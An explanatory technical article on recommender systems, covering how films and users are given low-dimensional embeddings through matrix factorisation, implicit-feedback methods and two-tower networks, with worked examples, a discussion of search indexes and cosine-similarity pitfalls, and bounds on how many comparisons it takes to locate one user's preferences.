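# Representing preferences over very large option sets with low-dimensional embeddings

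## The problem of inferring one person's preferences among twenty million films

Preference inference uses a few of a person's earlier answers to predict which items they would choose or enjoy. The items may be films, songs, products or passages of text, and the full set of them is called the option set, or catalogue. Its size, n, is often far larger than anyone could look through, so a streaming service or shop has to generalise from the few items each person has given answers about. The usual method gives every item and every person a short list of numbers, called an embedding or vector, and predicts a person's score for an item from their two lists. The length of each list is the dimension, d, and "low-dimensional" means that d is far smaller than n.

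The running example is a service that holds n = 20 million films and describes each by d = 50 numbers. A new subscriber, Ana, has told the service nothing yet, and it has to find the films she would most like to watch.

Real collections of film ratings cover far fewer than twenty million films. The Netflix Prize, a public contest in predicting ratings that ran from 2006 to 2009, covered 17,770. MovieLens 32M, a data set from a free recommendation site, holds 32,000,204 ratings of 87,585 films by 200,948 users, according to GroupLens' *ml 32m README*. Those ratings fill less than 0.2 percent of a table with a row for every user and a column for every film. YouTube reported in April 2025 that people had uploaded over 20 billion videos and were adding more than 20 million a day, so the twenty million films in the example equal about one day's uploads. Large online shops and text collections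 can also hold 20 million items or more.

### The cost of asking without structure

The simplest question to ask Ana is whether she prefers film A or film B. Twenty million films make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or about 200 trillion. She need not compare them all, because if she prefers A to B and B to C, the service can infer that she prefers A to C. *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) gives the limit on this saving. There are n! possible orders of n films, and each answer carries at most one bit, so it is guaranteed to rule out at most half of the remaining orders. A full ranking therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons, or about 456 million. Standard sorting methods need roughly n log₂ n, or 485 million, which is close to the minimum.

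Finding only her favourite film takes fewer comparisons, but still far too many. The service can rule out a film only once that film has lost a comparison, and each comparison has one loser, so ruling out every film but the best takes n − 1 = 19,999,999 comparisons. Choosing the comparisons cleverly does not reduce this number as long as her answer about two films gives no information about a third.

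At one answer per second, day and night, Ana would finish the full ranking in a little over fourteen years. People are slower than that. Smucker and Chamani (2025), in *Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives*, had MovieLens users judge films from a poster, a plot summary and details such as the cast, and they took an average of 20.3 seconds per film. This rate is per film, not per comparison, but at that pace a single pass through 20 million films would take almost thirteen years. The participants who completed the study judged about 670 films each. All these counts also assume that Ana never contradicts herself; if she sometimes does, the service has to repeat questions.

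Jamieson and Nowak use an eye test to show why inferring preferences is easier than the number of options suggests. There are millions of possible lens prescriptions, yet an optician finds a good one with a handful of "better or worse?" questions. Because the optician knows how prescriptions relate to one another, each answer provides information about many of them. Film vectors are an attempt to represent the relationships among films so that answers about films can be used in the same way.

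### Utilities, ratings and comparisons

A utility is a number that is higher the more a person likes an item. Sorting the catalogue by utility gives a ranking, which keeps the order but not the size of the gaps. A rating is a number the person reports on a fixed scale, such as the ten steps from half a star to five stars on MovieLens. It reflects habit as well as liking, since one viewer's three stars may be another's four. *Latent Geometry of Taste* (Salako, 2026), which fits models to MovieLens 32M, gives each user and each film its own offset to absorb such differences before modelling personal taste. Comparisons avoid the scale, but they don't directly measure how strongly Ana prefers one film to the other.

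Services mostly have to work with less than any of these. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues, 2026) separates explicit signals such as ratings from implicit ones such as clicks, views and purchases. Implicit signals are plentiful but indirect, and their absence is ambiguous. If Ana hasn't clicked on a film, she may have disliked the look of it or never come across it.

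*Human Preference Models*, a set of lecture slides by Truong, lists the assumptions behind utility models: a utility function exists and determines the person's choices, the randomness in those choices has a known mathematical form, and the alternatives are finite and explicit. The slides also give the standard objections that choices vary with mood and with how someone asks the question, and that many people keep whatever option is the default. Adding the circumstances to the model as inputs partly answers these objections, since the model can then treat Ana watching with her children on a Sunday differently from Ana alone at midnight, but this helps only with circumstances that the service can observe.

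The Bradley–Terry model supplies the link between utilities and comparisons. If s(A) and s(B) are Ana's scores for two films, then

P(Ana prefers A to B) = exp(s(A)) / (exp(s(A)) + exp(s(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B)))).

The probability that a person prefers one film to another depends only on the difference between the two films' scores. When the scores are equal, each film has an even chance of being preferred. The higher-scoring film is preferred with probability 73 percent when the gap is 1, 88 percent when it is 2 and 95 percent when it is 3. Adding ten to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so comparisons cannot show how much the person likes a film in absolute terms.

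When extended to menus of more than two films, the model also implies that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever else is on offer, a condition economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), a textbook, identifies differences between people as a key limitation of this condition. Suppose half of the subscribers always choose horror and the other half always choose comedy. One horror film and one comedy would draw equal audiences. If the service adds a second, very similar horror film, the horror fans split evenly between the two, so the original horror film draws a quarter of the audience while the comedy still draws half. No single set of scores for the whole population reproduces that shift, although the model fits each individual subscriber well. Ana therefore needs her own scores, which without further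 structure means 20 million unknown numbers.

### The inner-product and ideal-point models

Embeddings reduce those 20 million unknowns to 50. In the inner-product model, Ana has a vector u, each film has a vector v, and her score for the film is

s = u · v = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u₅₀v₅₀.

The entries of u and v are fitted to data and need not correspond to any trait with a name, but each entry of v can be thought of as the amount of some trait in the film, and the matching entry of u as Ana's appetite for it. When everyone's scores have this form, the table of scores has low rank. For a million subscribers, the table has 20 trillion cells, and about 1.05 billion numbers (50 for each subscriber and 50 for each film) are enough to reconstruct them all.

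The ideal-point model puts people and films in the same space. Ana's vector marks the film she would like best if it existed, and her score falls with distance from it:

s = −‖u − v‖ = −√((u₁ − v₁)² + (u₂ − v₂)² + … + (u₅₀ − v₅₀)²).

An example with d = 2 shows how the models differ. The two entries stand for suspense and comedy. Film A has a little of both, film B has twice as much of both, and film C is all suspense. Ana's vector is (1, 1), and another subscriber, Ben, has the vector (4, 0).

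| Film | Vector | Ana, inner product | Ana, ideal point | Ben, inner product | Ben, ideal point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 4 | −3.16 |
| B | (2, 2) | 4 | −1.41 | 8 | −2.83 |
| C | (3, 0) | 3 | −2.24 | 12 | −1 |

For Ben, both models give the order C, B, A. For Ana, the inner-product model gives B, C, A and the ideal-point model gives A, B, C, so her favourite under the ideal-point model comes last under the inner-product model. The orders differ because the inner-product model doesn't penalise a film for having too much of a quality she likes. Film B's vector is exactly double film A's, so anyone with a positive inner-product score for A has twice that score for B. Under the ideal-point model, a film's score falls as it moves past the person's ideal point. The Bradley–Terry formula gives Ana a 12 percent chance of picking A over B using the inner-product scores and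 an 80 percent chance using the ideal-point scores.

The two models differ less when each can use its own vector for Ana. Jamieson and Nowak point out that the ideal-point model contains the inner-product model, and the films in the table illustrate this. If Ana's point moves from (1, 1) to (10, 10), her distances to A, B and C become 12.7, 11.3 and 12.2, which gives the inner-product order. From far enough away, the ranking depends only on how far each film lies in Ana's direction. Converting the other way takes one extra dimension. Squared distance expands to ‖u‖² − 2u · v + ‖v‖², and ‖u‖² is the same for every film, so ranking by nearness is the same as ranking by 2u · v − ‖v‖². This can be written as an inner product by adding each film vector's squared length to it as an extra entry. A separate offset for each film, like Salako's, has the same effect. For rankings, then, the difference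 between the models amounts to about one dimension in fifty.

### Learning the vectors and locating a new person

A service starts without knowing either the film vectors or the user vectors. It estimates both together by looking for values that reproduce the ratings or choices of many people. In the running example, the film vectors alone contain a billion numbers, and Ana's data has a negligible effect on them.

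Locating Ana is a much smaller job because the service holds the film vectors fixed and estimates only her 50 numbers from whatever answers she gives. Jamieson and Nowak assume that the film positions are known and ask how few comparisons are needed to locate the person, so their results don't cover how much data it took to learn the film positions. The two tasks also differ in the cold-start problem, which arises when a person or an item has no ratings or choices yet. A few answers from Ana begin to solve it for her, whereas a new film has to wait for viewers unless the service can build its vector from a description.

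Salako did both tasks. After fitting vectors to the MovieLens ratings, he invented a user who had given five stars to *Toy Story*, *Toy Story 3* and *The Lion King*, and he computed that user's vector in one step without changing the film vectors. When he gave little weight to general popularity, the top ten included *Toy Story 2*, *Toy Story 4*, *Inside Out* and *Finding Dory*, but *Irreversible*, a French drama notorious for its graphic violence, ranked first. One invented profile proves little for or against the method, but the odd result is not surprising, because Salako's preferred model has ten dimensions and three ratings cannot determine ten numbers. A penalty on large entries determines what the ratings leave open, without any evidence about the user.

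### Approximation error and estimation error

Too few answers are only one way for a prediction to fail. The film vectors may be unable to express what the person likes, however many answers the person gives. The approximation error, ε, measures this inability. It is the largest gap, over all films, between the person's true scores and the scores from the best possible user vector:

ε = min over u of ( max over films of | true score − u · v | ).

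Suppose Ana's true scores for the three films in the table are 5 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C. An inner-product model must give B twice the score of A. Its closest fit is 3, 6 and 3, with u = (1, 2), so ε = 2 and the model ranks B first even though Ana's favourite is A. More answers from her will not fix this error. A model is called misspecified when ε is above zero.

The remaining part, estimation error, comes from having too few answers or answers that are too noisy, and it shrinks as data accumulate. Raising the dimension tends to lower approximation error but raise estimation error, because the same data must determine more numbers. Salako's results illustrate this tradeoff, although he describes them in terms of underfitting and overfitting. He trained on 80 percent of each user's ratings and held out the other 20 percent. The typical miss on the training ratings fell from 0.79 stars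 with 2 dimensions to 0.70 with 10, 0.54 with 50, and 0.44 with 100. On the held-out ratings, it fell from 0.81 with 2 dimensions to 0.78 with 10, then rose to 0.86 with 50 and 0.93 with 100.

At every number of dimensions, the strongest penalty Salako tried gave the lowest held-out error, so the larger models might have done better with a stronger one. We therefore can't conclude that ten dimensions are right and the running example's fifty are too many.

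The same mistake can also be estimation error in one task and approximation error in another. If the service learned its film vectors from too little data, the mistakes in them are estimation error in the task of learning them. When Ana arrives, the vectors are fixed, so those mistakes become part of the approximation error in inferring her preferences, and she cannot remove them by answering more questions.

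### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical results cover catalogues of any size, but only under their assumptions, and no proof can establish that Ana's tastes fit into 50 dimensions. Researchers can test such an assumption cheaply and repeatably on recorded data from real people, usually by hiding part of the record and predicting it. As Mancino and colleagues note, this treats past behaviour as a fair proxy for preference. On MovieLens the proxy is weak. Smucker and Chamani compared 22 sets of recommendations and found that recommending the films with the most ratings ranked in the middle on held-out ratings, but near the bottom when 51 users said which films they wanted to watch. Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, compared rankings of 97 model configurations based on recorded data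 with rankings based on those users' judgements. The agreement, measured by Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones), never exceeded 0.43. In studies with human judges, researchers can ask people directly what they want under controlled conditions, but the groups are small and sometimes unusual. Smucker and Chamani's participants had rated an average of 1,425 films each, against 191 for a random sample of fairly active MovieLens users. In a field trial, a company shows different versions of its system to different groups of customers and records what they do. Mancino and colleagues describe this as the most realistic test, though few researchers have access to a live service and trials are hard to reproduce on another platform. Field trials also typically measure engagement, purchases or revenue, which may not reflect preference, since Ana may finish a film that she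 would not choose again.

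## How film and user vectors are learned

A service learns its vectors by minimising an objective function, a formula that scores how badly any set of film and user vectors fits the recorded data. Methods differ mainly in the data they fit (ratings, views or film descriptions) and in how the formula treats films a person has never rated or watched.

### Fitting vectors to ratings

Matrix factorisation looks for vectors whose inner products reproduce a table of ratings. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, describe the form they used while they were leading the Netflix Prize. It minimises

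Σ (r − u · v)² + λ (Σ ‖u‖² + Σ ‖v‖²).

The first sum runs over the known ratings and skips empty cells. In it, r is the rating, u the vector of the person who gave it and v the vector of the film. The other two sums, over all people and all films, penalize large entries, which favors vectors with smaller entries when several sets fit the known ratings equally well. Engineers set the strength of the penalty, λ, by trying several values and keeping the one whose vectors best predict ratings held back from training.

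The model can also include an offset for each person and each film, as Salako's does. In an example from Koren and colleagues, the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 stars more than the average film, and Joe tends to give 0.3 stars less than the average person. Without the vectors, Joe's predicted rating for *Titanic* is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars. The fuller model adds these offsets to u · v and learns them together with the vectors. Koren and colleagues also let the offsets and user vectors change over time, but keep each film's vector fixed.

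One way to minimise the objective is stochastic gradient descent. It takes one known rating at a time, computes the error e = r − u · v, and adjusts both vectors slightly:

u ← u + γ (e v − λ u)

v ← v + γ (e u − λ v)

Here γ is a small step size. If the prediction was too low, e is positive and each vector moves a little in the direction of the other, which raises their inner product. The λ terms shrink both vectors. The procedure goes through the whole set of ratings many times.

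The other common way is alternating least squares. Minimising over all the vectors at once is hard because the formula multiplies unknowns by unknowns. If the film vectors stay fixed, however, each person's best vector has an exact solution:

u = (Σ v vᵀ + λI)⁻¹ Σ r v,

where both sums run over the films that the person rated and I is the identity matrix. With d = 50, this means solving 50 linear equations in 50 unknowns. The procedure then fixes the people and solves for the films in the same way, and repeats. No step can raise the objective, although the procedure may settle on a solution that is not the best possible one. Each person's equations are independent of everyone else's, so many processors can share the work.

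In practice the two procedures often minimise slightly different objectives. *Revisiting the Performance of iALS on Item Recommendation Benchmarks* (Rendle, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that gradient descent shrinks a film's vector each time it processes one of that film's ratings. A film with 10,000 ratings therefore gets the penalty 10,000 times, while plain alternating least squares applies it once. This heavier penalty on popular films and active people seems to be part of the reason gradient descent had given clearly better rating predictions. Rendle and colleagues add an exponent to the penalty so that alternating least squares can also penalise popular films and active people more heavily.

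### One alternating step by hand

Carla, Dev and Elif have rated some of four films, W, X, Y and Z:

| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 4 | 4 | – | 1 |
| Dev | 1 | – | 5 | 3 |
| Elif | 4 | 3 | 2 | – |

The average rating is 3. Subtracting it leaves +1, +1 and −2 for Carla, −2, +2 and 0 for Dev, and +1, 0 and −1 for Elif. To keep the arithmetic short, let each person and film have a single number (d = 1), let λ = 1, and start the films at arbitrary values: 1 for W and X, −1 for Y and Z. With one dimension, the solution for a person reduces to

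u = Σ r v / (λ + Σ v²).

Solving for the people first, with the films fixed, gives:

- Carla: (1 × 1 + 1 × 1 + (−2) × (−1)) / (1 + 3) = 4/4 = 1
- Dev: ((−2) × 1 + 2 × (−1) + 0 × (−1)) / (1 + 3) = −4/4 = −1
- Elif: (1 × 1 + 0 × 1 + (−1) × (−1)) / (1 + 3) = 2/4 = 0.5

Now the people stay fixed and the films move:

- W: (1 × 1 + (−2) × (−1) + 1 × 0.5) / (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.25) = 3.5/3.25 = 1.08
- X: (1 × 1 + 0 × 0.5) / (1 + 1 + 0.25) = 1/2.25 = 0.44
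- Y: (2 × (−1) + (−1) × 0.5) / (1 + 1 + 0.25) = −2.5/2.25 = −1.11
- Z: ((−2) × 1 + 0 × (−1)) / (1 + 1 + 1) = −2/3 = −0.67

The objective is 20 if all three people start at zero. It falls to 11 after the first half of the step and to 9.9 after the second. The empty cells can now be predicted too. For example, Carla's predicted rating for film Y is 3 + 1 × (−1.11), or about 1.9 stars. It is low because Dev, who disagreed with her about W, loved Y, while Elif, who partly shares her taste, disliked it. Further rounds change the numbers by less and less. Salako ran 20 rounds on MovieLens 32M, and the error on held-out ratings had levelled off by about the fifteenth.

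The same formula gives a new user's number. If Ana gives W five stars (+2), her number is 2 × 1.08 / (1 + 1.08²), or about 1.0, and the model predicts that she would give W 4.1 stars. The prediction is below her actual rating because the penalty pulls her number strongly toward zero when she has only one rating.

### Learning from views and clicks

The ratings objective doesn't work when the data only show which films each person watched. Every known entry is a 1, for "watched", so the vectors can fit the data perfectly by predicting 1 for every person and film. The objective therefore has to include unwatched films without treating them as dislikes.

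In 2008 Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, solved this for a television recommender by splitting each observation into a preference and a confidence. The preference p is 1 if the person has watched any of the programme and 0 if not. The confidence is c = 1 + αr, where r counts how many times the person watched it (0.7 for someone who stopped at 70 percent) and α is a constant for which 40 worked well. An unwatched programme gets confidence 1, a programme watched once gets 41, and one watched twice gets 81. The vectors minimise

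Σ c (p − u · v)² + λ (Σ ‖u‖² + Σ ‖v‖²),

and this time the first sum covers every pair of a person and a programme. Missing a zero costs little, while missing a one costs a lot. Repeat viewing raises the confidence and leaves the preference at 1, because someone may see a favourite film once and follow a series they merely like every week. A single view is weak evidence, since the viewer may have been asleep or left the television on after the previous show.

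With a million subscribers and 20 million films, the first sum has 20 trillion terms, far too many for gradient steps over each one. Alternating least squares avoids most of the work with a piece of algebra. The matrix needed for each person is

Σ c v vᵀ (all films) = Σ v vᵀ (all films) + Σ (c − 1) v vᵀ (watched films only).

The first sum on the right is the same for every subscriber, so the service computes it once per round. The second involves only the films the subscriber has watched. If each subscriber has watched 200 films, one full round takes roughly 4 trillion multiplications instead of about 100,000 trillion.

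Rendle and colleagues (2021) make the objective easier to tune by giving the sum over all pairs its own weight. If that weight is zero, the model predicts 1 everywhere, and if it is very large, the model predicts 0 everywhere. They advise searching over this weight and λ together. On MovieLens 20M, an older release of the data that Salako used, they found that 2,000 dimensions worked best and that the penalty prevented overfitting, even though the average user had only 73 ratings. This result is hard to compare with Salako's ten dimensions, because he predicted stars and they predicted which films would appear in a person's history, but it adds to the suspicion that his larger models needed a stronger penalty.

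A different approach turns the record of views into comparisons. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, a paper first presented in 2009, assume that a person prefers each film they have watched to each film they have not. For a watched film i and an unwatched film j, the model gives the probability of this preference by the Bradley–Terry formula, and the vectors maximise

Σ ln σ(u · vᵢ − u · vⱼ) − λ (Σ ‖u‖² + Σ ‖v‖²),

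where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). A subscriber who has watched 200 films out of 20 million supplies about 4 billion such pairs, so the training procedure draws them at random. For each draw it computes e, the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong order, and then makes the step

u ← u + γ (e (vᵢ − vⱼ) − λu),

with matching steps for the two films. (The paper prints a plus sign before the penalty term, but its own objective requires a minus.) If the watched film already leads by 3 points, e is 0.05 and little changes. If it trails by 3 points, e is 0.95 and the step is nineteen times as large. Random order matters because going through the data person by person produces long runs of steps about the same watched film, and training then converges much more slowly.

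The argument for comparisons is that the films a service will want to recommend later are all currently unwatched. A model flexible enough to fit the zeros exactly would score all of those films at zero and could not rank them, so a method that fits zeros works only because something, such as the penalty, stops it from fitting them too closely. The pairwise objective leaves the order among unwatched films open, but it still treats every film Ana has never come across as one she likes less than everything she has seen. It also hasn't proved more accurate in general. The 2021 paper by Rendle, Koren and others reports that carefully tuned weighted least squares does as well as or better than several methods built for ranking.

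### Two-tower networks

Matrix factorisation learns a separate vector for each person and each film. A two-tower network instead computes these vectors with two neural networks. The user tower takes a person's history and outputs 50 numbers, and the item tower does the same for a film's features, such as its title, genre, language and cast. The score is the inner product of the two outputs, so the table of scores has rank at most 50, however large the networks are. The service can update Ana's vector as soon as she watches something, without retraining, and it can compute all the film vectors in advance.

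Khrylchenko, Baikalov and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the LogQ Correction*, describe how companies train such networks. Training treats each recorded view as the answer to a multiple-choice question with 20 million options: which film did this person watch? The model's probability for film i is

P(i) = exp(u · vᵢ) / Σ exp(u · vⱼ),

where the sum covers the whole catalogue. This formula, called the softmax, extends Bradley–Terry from two films to all of them. Training minimises −ln P(i) for the film the person watched. Each step raises the score of that film and lowers the score of every other film in proportion to its current probability.

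In the running example, the sum takes a billion multiplications for a single view, and the item tower would have to recompute 20 million vectors whenever its settings changed. Sampled softmax replaces this with a sum over a few thousand films. Drawing the sample from the training batch takes the least computation. The computer processes several thousand views at a time, so the films other people in the batch watched can stand in for the ones Ana didn't watch, and their vectors have already been computed.

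This shortcut penalizes popular films too heavily. Suppose a hit accounts for one view in a thousand and an obscure documentary for one in ten million. The hit is sampled as an unwatched alternative 10,000 times as often, and each time training pushes its score down. The standard correction, which Khrylchenko and colleagues credit to Yi and colleagues at Google in 2019, subtracts ln Q from each score in the sum, where Q is the film's chance of appearing in the sample. When the scores are exponentiated, this multiplies the hit's term by a thousand and the documentary's by ten million. The documentary's extra weight offsets, on average, how rarely it is sampled.

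Khrylchenko and colleagues at Yandex noticed that the standard formula also applies this correction to the watched film. The correction doesn't fit that film, because it is always in the sum rather than included by chance. They remove the watched film from the sum and multiply the whole loss by 1 − P(i), the model's current probability of choosing some other film. A view that the model already predicts with high probability then has little influence.

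They tested the change on a music service with over 300 billion recorded interactions, using 8,192 alternatives from the batch and 8,192 drawn evenly from the catalogue for each training example. They measured what share of people's next-day listening appeared in the top 1,000 results from an index of about 2 million items. The share was 31 percent without any correction, 43 percent with the standard correction and 46 percent with the new one. In the top ten, the standard correction did slightly better than the new one (7.6 against 7.0 percent). The top thousand matters more here because a slower model re-ranks those candidates before anyone sees them. Outsiders can't repeat this test because the data and the exact network are confidential. On two small public data sets, no single loss was consistently best.

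### Vectors for films that nobody has watched

A two-tower network can compute a vector for a film with no viewing history (a cold start) if its item tower uses only features the film has from the first day, such as its synopsis, cast, poster or soundtrack. Many item towers also use the film's ID, and that part of the network has not been trained for a new film.

People can supply the features by hand. At the Music Genome Project, which Koren and colleagues cite as a success of this approach, trained analysts scored each song on hundreds of musical characteristics for the radio service Pandora. Software now does most of this work. A language model can turn a synopsis into several hundred numbers and an image model can do the same for a poster. Call the combined list x. The service then takes the films that already have reliable vectors and finds the matrix W that minimises

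Σ ‖v − Wx‖² + a penalty on large entries of W.

Wx is the first guess at a new film's vector and can also serve as the starting point once ratings arrive. If the penalty λ‖v‖² in the matrix-factorisation objective is replaced with λ‖v − Wx‖², the film's vector equals Wx when there are no ratings and moves away from it as they accumulate. Suppose a fifth film in the hand-worked example has a predicted value of 0.8 based on its description. When Carla, whose number is 1, gives the film five stars (+2), its value becomes (0.8 + 2 × 1) / (1 + 1) = 1.4. After a few hundred ratings, the description has little effect on the film's value.

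Descriptions are a weaker source than behaviour. A synopsis describes what happens in a film but seldom whether the film is good, and two films with interchangeable synopses get nearly the same vector. Koren and colleagues judge behaviour-based methods to be generally more accurate and content-based methods to be better for new items. Additional information can also help represent people with short histories. Koren and colleagues add to a person's vector a learned vector for each film the person has watched and each known attribute, such as age group.

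### Storing and searching the vectors

At 4 bytes each, the billion numbers in the film vectors take up about 4 GB, which fits in the memory of an ordinary laptop. The vectors of a million subscribers add only 0.2 GB.

Finding Ana's top-k set exactly requires 20 million inner products, or a billion multiplications. One computer can do that in a fraction of a second, but a busy service must answer thousands of people every second. Live systems also often search tens or hundreds of millions of items, according to Khrylchenko and colleagues. These systems therefore use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which finds most of the highest-scoring films without scoring every film.

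One version sorts the films into clusters beforehand. With 4,500 clusters, each holds about 4,400 films whose vectors lie close together. When Ana opens the app, the service scores the 4,500 cluster centres against her vector, picks the best 20 clusters and scores only the films in them. That takes about 93,000 inner products instead of 20 million. The search may miss a film that Ana would love if it lies just inside a skipped cluster. Searching more clusters makes such misses rarer but takes longer. Another version links each film to a few dozen neighbours. The search starts at some film, moves to a linked film that scores higher, and continues from the best films found so far until no link leads to an improvement. Storing 32 links per film at 4 bytes each adds about 2.6 GB of memory.

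The service can compress each vector by splitting it into ten groups of five numbers and replacing each group with the closest of 256 typical patterns. One byte records each choice, so a film's vector takes 10 bytes instead of 200, and the whole catalogue fits into 0.2 GB. Scores computed from the patterns are approximate, so the service usually rescores the few thousand highest-scoring films with their full vectors.

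Many search programs find the vector at the shortest distance, not the one with the highest inner product. Adding one coordinate to every vector turns the inner-product search into a distance search. If L is the length of the longest film vector, the extra entry is √(L² − ‖v‖²) for a film with vector v and zero for Ana, whose vector is u. All films then have length L, and the squared distance from Ana to a film is ‖u‖² + L² − 2u · v, which is smallest where the inner product is largest. For the films A (1, 1), B (2, 2) and C (3, 0) from the earlier table and Ana at (1, 1), L² is 9 and the squared distances are 7, 3 and 5, so the films rank B, C, A, the same as by inner product.

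Engineers check an index by scoring every film for a sample of users and counting how many of the true top-k films the fast search returns. The search may miss a film that the model scored correctly, so this error is separate from approximation error and estimation error.

### Different vectors, same predictions

Many different sets of vectors make exactly the same predictions. Take any invertible 50 × 50 matrix M, replace every user vector u with Mᵀu and every film vector v with M⁻¹v, and each inner product stays as it was:

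(Mᵀu) · (M⁻¹v) = uᵀMM⁻¹v = u · v.

The simplest case is a change of scale in one coordinate. The table below shows the result of dividing or multiplying the first coordinate of two films by ten and doing the opposite to Ana's first coordinate. It also gives the cosine similarity of the films, which is the inner product of their vectors divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

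| First film coordinate | Film B | Film C | Ana | Score for B | Score for C | Cosine of B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| as learned | (2, 2) | (3, 0) | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 0.71 |
| divided by 10 | (0.2, 2) | (0.3, 0) | (10, 1) | 4 | 3 | 0.10 |
| multiplied by 10 | (20, 2) | (30, 0) | (0.1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 0.995 |

Ana's scores never change, but the two films go from almost unrelated to almost identical by cosine similarity, a measure people often use to find similar items. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), for example, fits a model to the viewing of about two million US Netflix users and compares titles by the cosine similarity of their learned vectors.

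Whether such comparisons are arbitrary depends on the penalty used in training. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024), a paper from Netflix, shows this for linear models. If the penalty applies only to the predicted scores (the products u · v), the objective doesn't fix the scale of each coordinate, and the cosines can be almost arbitrary. In the extreme case, when the model has as many dimensions as there are items, one permitted choice of scale makes the similarity between any two different items exactly zero. If the penalty applies to the user vectors and the film vectors separately, as in the objectives for ratings and views above, stretching a coordinate changes the penalty, so training determines the scale. The vectors can still be rotated or reflected, but this doesn't change their lengths or the angles between them.

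Separate penalties select a unique scale, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether that scale is the best for judging similarity. In their simulation of 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, the cosine similarities varied greatly with the penalty and the scale. They expect deep networks to have the same problem, perhaps in a worse form, because different layers often have different penalties, but they did not test this. Their suggested remedies include comparing people by their predicted scores for all items, which do not depend on the coordinates, and training with cosine similarity from the start.

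Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the result and argues for that second remedy. If every film vector must have length 1 throughout training, the scale cannot drift, because stretching a coordinate would change the length of most vectors. Squared distance then equals 2 − 2 × cosine, so distance and cosine rank films in the same order. Shortening the vectors to length 1 after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary scale has already changed their directions. Bouhsine overlooks in his proof that stretching some coordinates and shrinking others can leave a vector's length unchanged. With a large and varied catalogue this cannot happen for every film at once, so his conclusion holds in practice. He also doesn't consider that the rule erases differences in length. Films A (1, 1) and B (2, 2) point the same way, so at length 1 they become identical, and only a separate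 offset can then express that one has a stronger pull than the other.

Even where the cosines are unique, the vectors can be rotated without changing any prediction, so a single coordinate has no meaning of its own. If one coordinate measured seriousness and another quirkiness, a rotation by 45 degrees would replace them with two mixtures of both. Koren and colleagues did find interpretable axes in the Netflix Prize data. The first ran from lowbrow comedy and horror to serious films with strong female leads, and the second from mainstream films to quirky independent ones. *Annie Hall* and *Citizen Kane* were close together on these two axes, and only the third separated them. But these axes were the most important dimensions of a matrix decomposition that orders them by how much of the variation in ratings each one explains, a convention that picks out one rotation among many that predict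 equally well. Groups of films are safer to interpret than axes, since a rotation moves a whole group together. In Salako's plot of his film vectors, *The Lion King* and *Shrek* are close to each other and far from *Goodfellas*, although his model had no information about genre.

The same freedom to rotate the vectors causes trouble when a service retrains its model. The new film vectors may be rotated relative to the old ones, and combining them with old user vectors would then produce meaningless scores. The service therefore has to recompute the user vectors whenever it replaces the film vectors.

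## Theory: how many answers locate one person when the film vectors are known

Once a service has its film vectors, learning Ana's taste means finding one point in a 50-dimensional space. Jamieson and Nowak worked out how many comparisons this takes under two assumptions. The first is that the service knows every film's vector and the vectors are correct, so Ana ranks films exactly by their distance from her ideal point. The second is that her answers never contradict that ranking. Jamieson and Nowak relax the second assumption later in their paper, but all their guarantees depend on the first, and nearly all later work on the problem keeps it.

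### Counting the possible rankings

If Ana prefers film A to film B, her ideal point is nearer to A, so it lies on A's side of the boundary halfway between them. In two dimensions the boundary is a line, and in 50 dimensions it is a hyperplane, a flat surface with 49 dimensions. For films A (1, 1) and B (2, 2) from the earlier table, the line is x + y = 3, and Ana's ideal point is below it. Her answer also determines some comparisons she has never made. For example, the boundary between A and a film D at (4, 4) is x + y = 5. Every point below the first line is also below the second, so she also prefers A to D.

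The boundaries for all pairs of films divide the space into cells, and everyone in the same cell ranks the films in the same order. Three films in the plane give three lines that meet at a point and form six cells, one for each possible order. Four films can be ordered in 24 ways but give only 18 cells, so six orders are impossible for anyone whose taste fits the model. With ten films, only 916 of the 3,628,800 orders are possible.

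For a large catalogue, a rough count is enough. There are about n²/2 pairs and therefore n²/2 hyperplanes. Any d of them meet at a corner, which gives about (n²/2)^d / d! corners, and the number of cells is about the same:

number of possible rankings ≈ n^(2d) / (2^d d!).

The minimum number of answers is again the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible rankings. For 20 million films and 50 dimensions, that is

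100 × log₂(20,000,000) − 50 − log₂(50!) ≈ 2,425 − 50 − 214 ≈ 2,160 answers.

Without the vectors, the minimum was 456 million answers. At one answer per second, Ana would finish in 36 minutes instead of fourteen years. At the 20 seconds that Smucker and Chamani's participants spent on each film, she would need about twelve hours, still far more than a new subscriber will give. The inner-product model needs about 40 fewer answers, because making Ana's vector longer or shorter doesn't change her ranking.

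### Asking only what earlier answers leave open

The minimum assumes that every answer rules out half of the remaining rankings. Jamieson and Nowak give a simple method that comes close to this on average:

1. Put the films in random order and start with the first one.
2. Insert the next film into the ranking so far by binary search, comparing it with the middle film, then with the middle of the remaining half, and so on.
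3. Before each comparison, check whether its hyperplane cuts through the region where Ana can still be. If it does, ask her. If it doesn't, her whole region lies on one side, and the service fills in the answer itself.

The check is a standard linear programming problem. The service has to go through up to 485 million comparisons, but Ana sees only the few that remain open.

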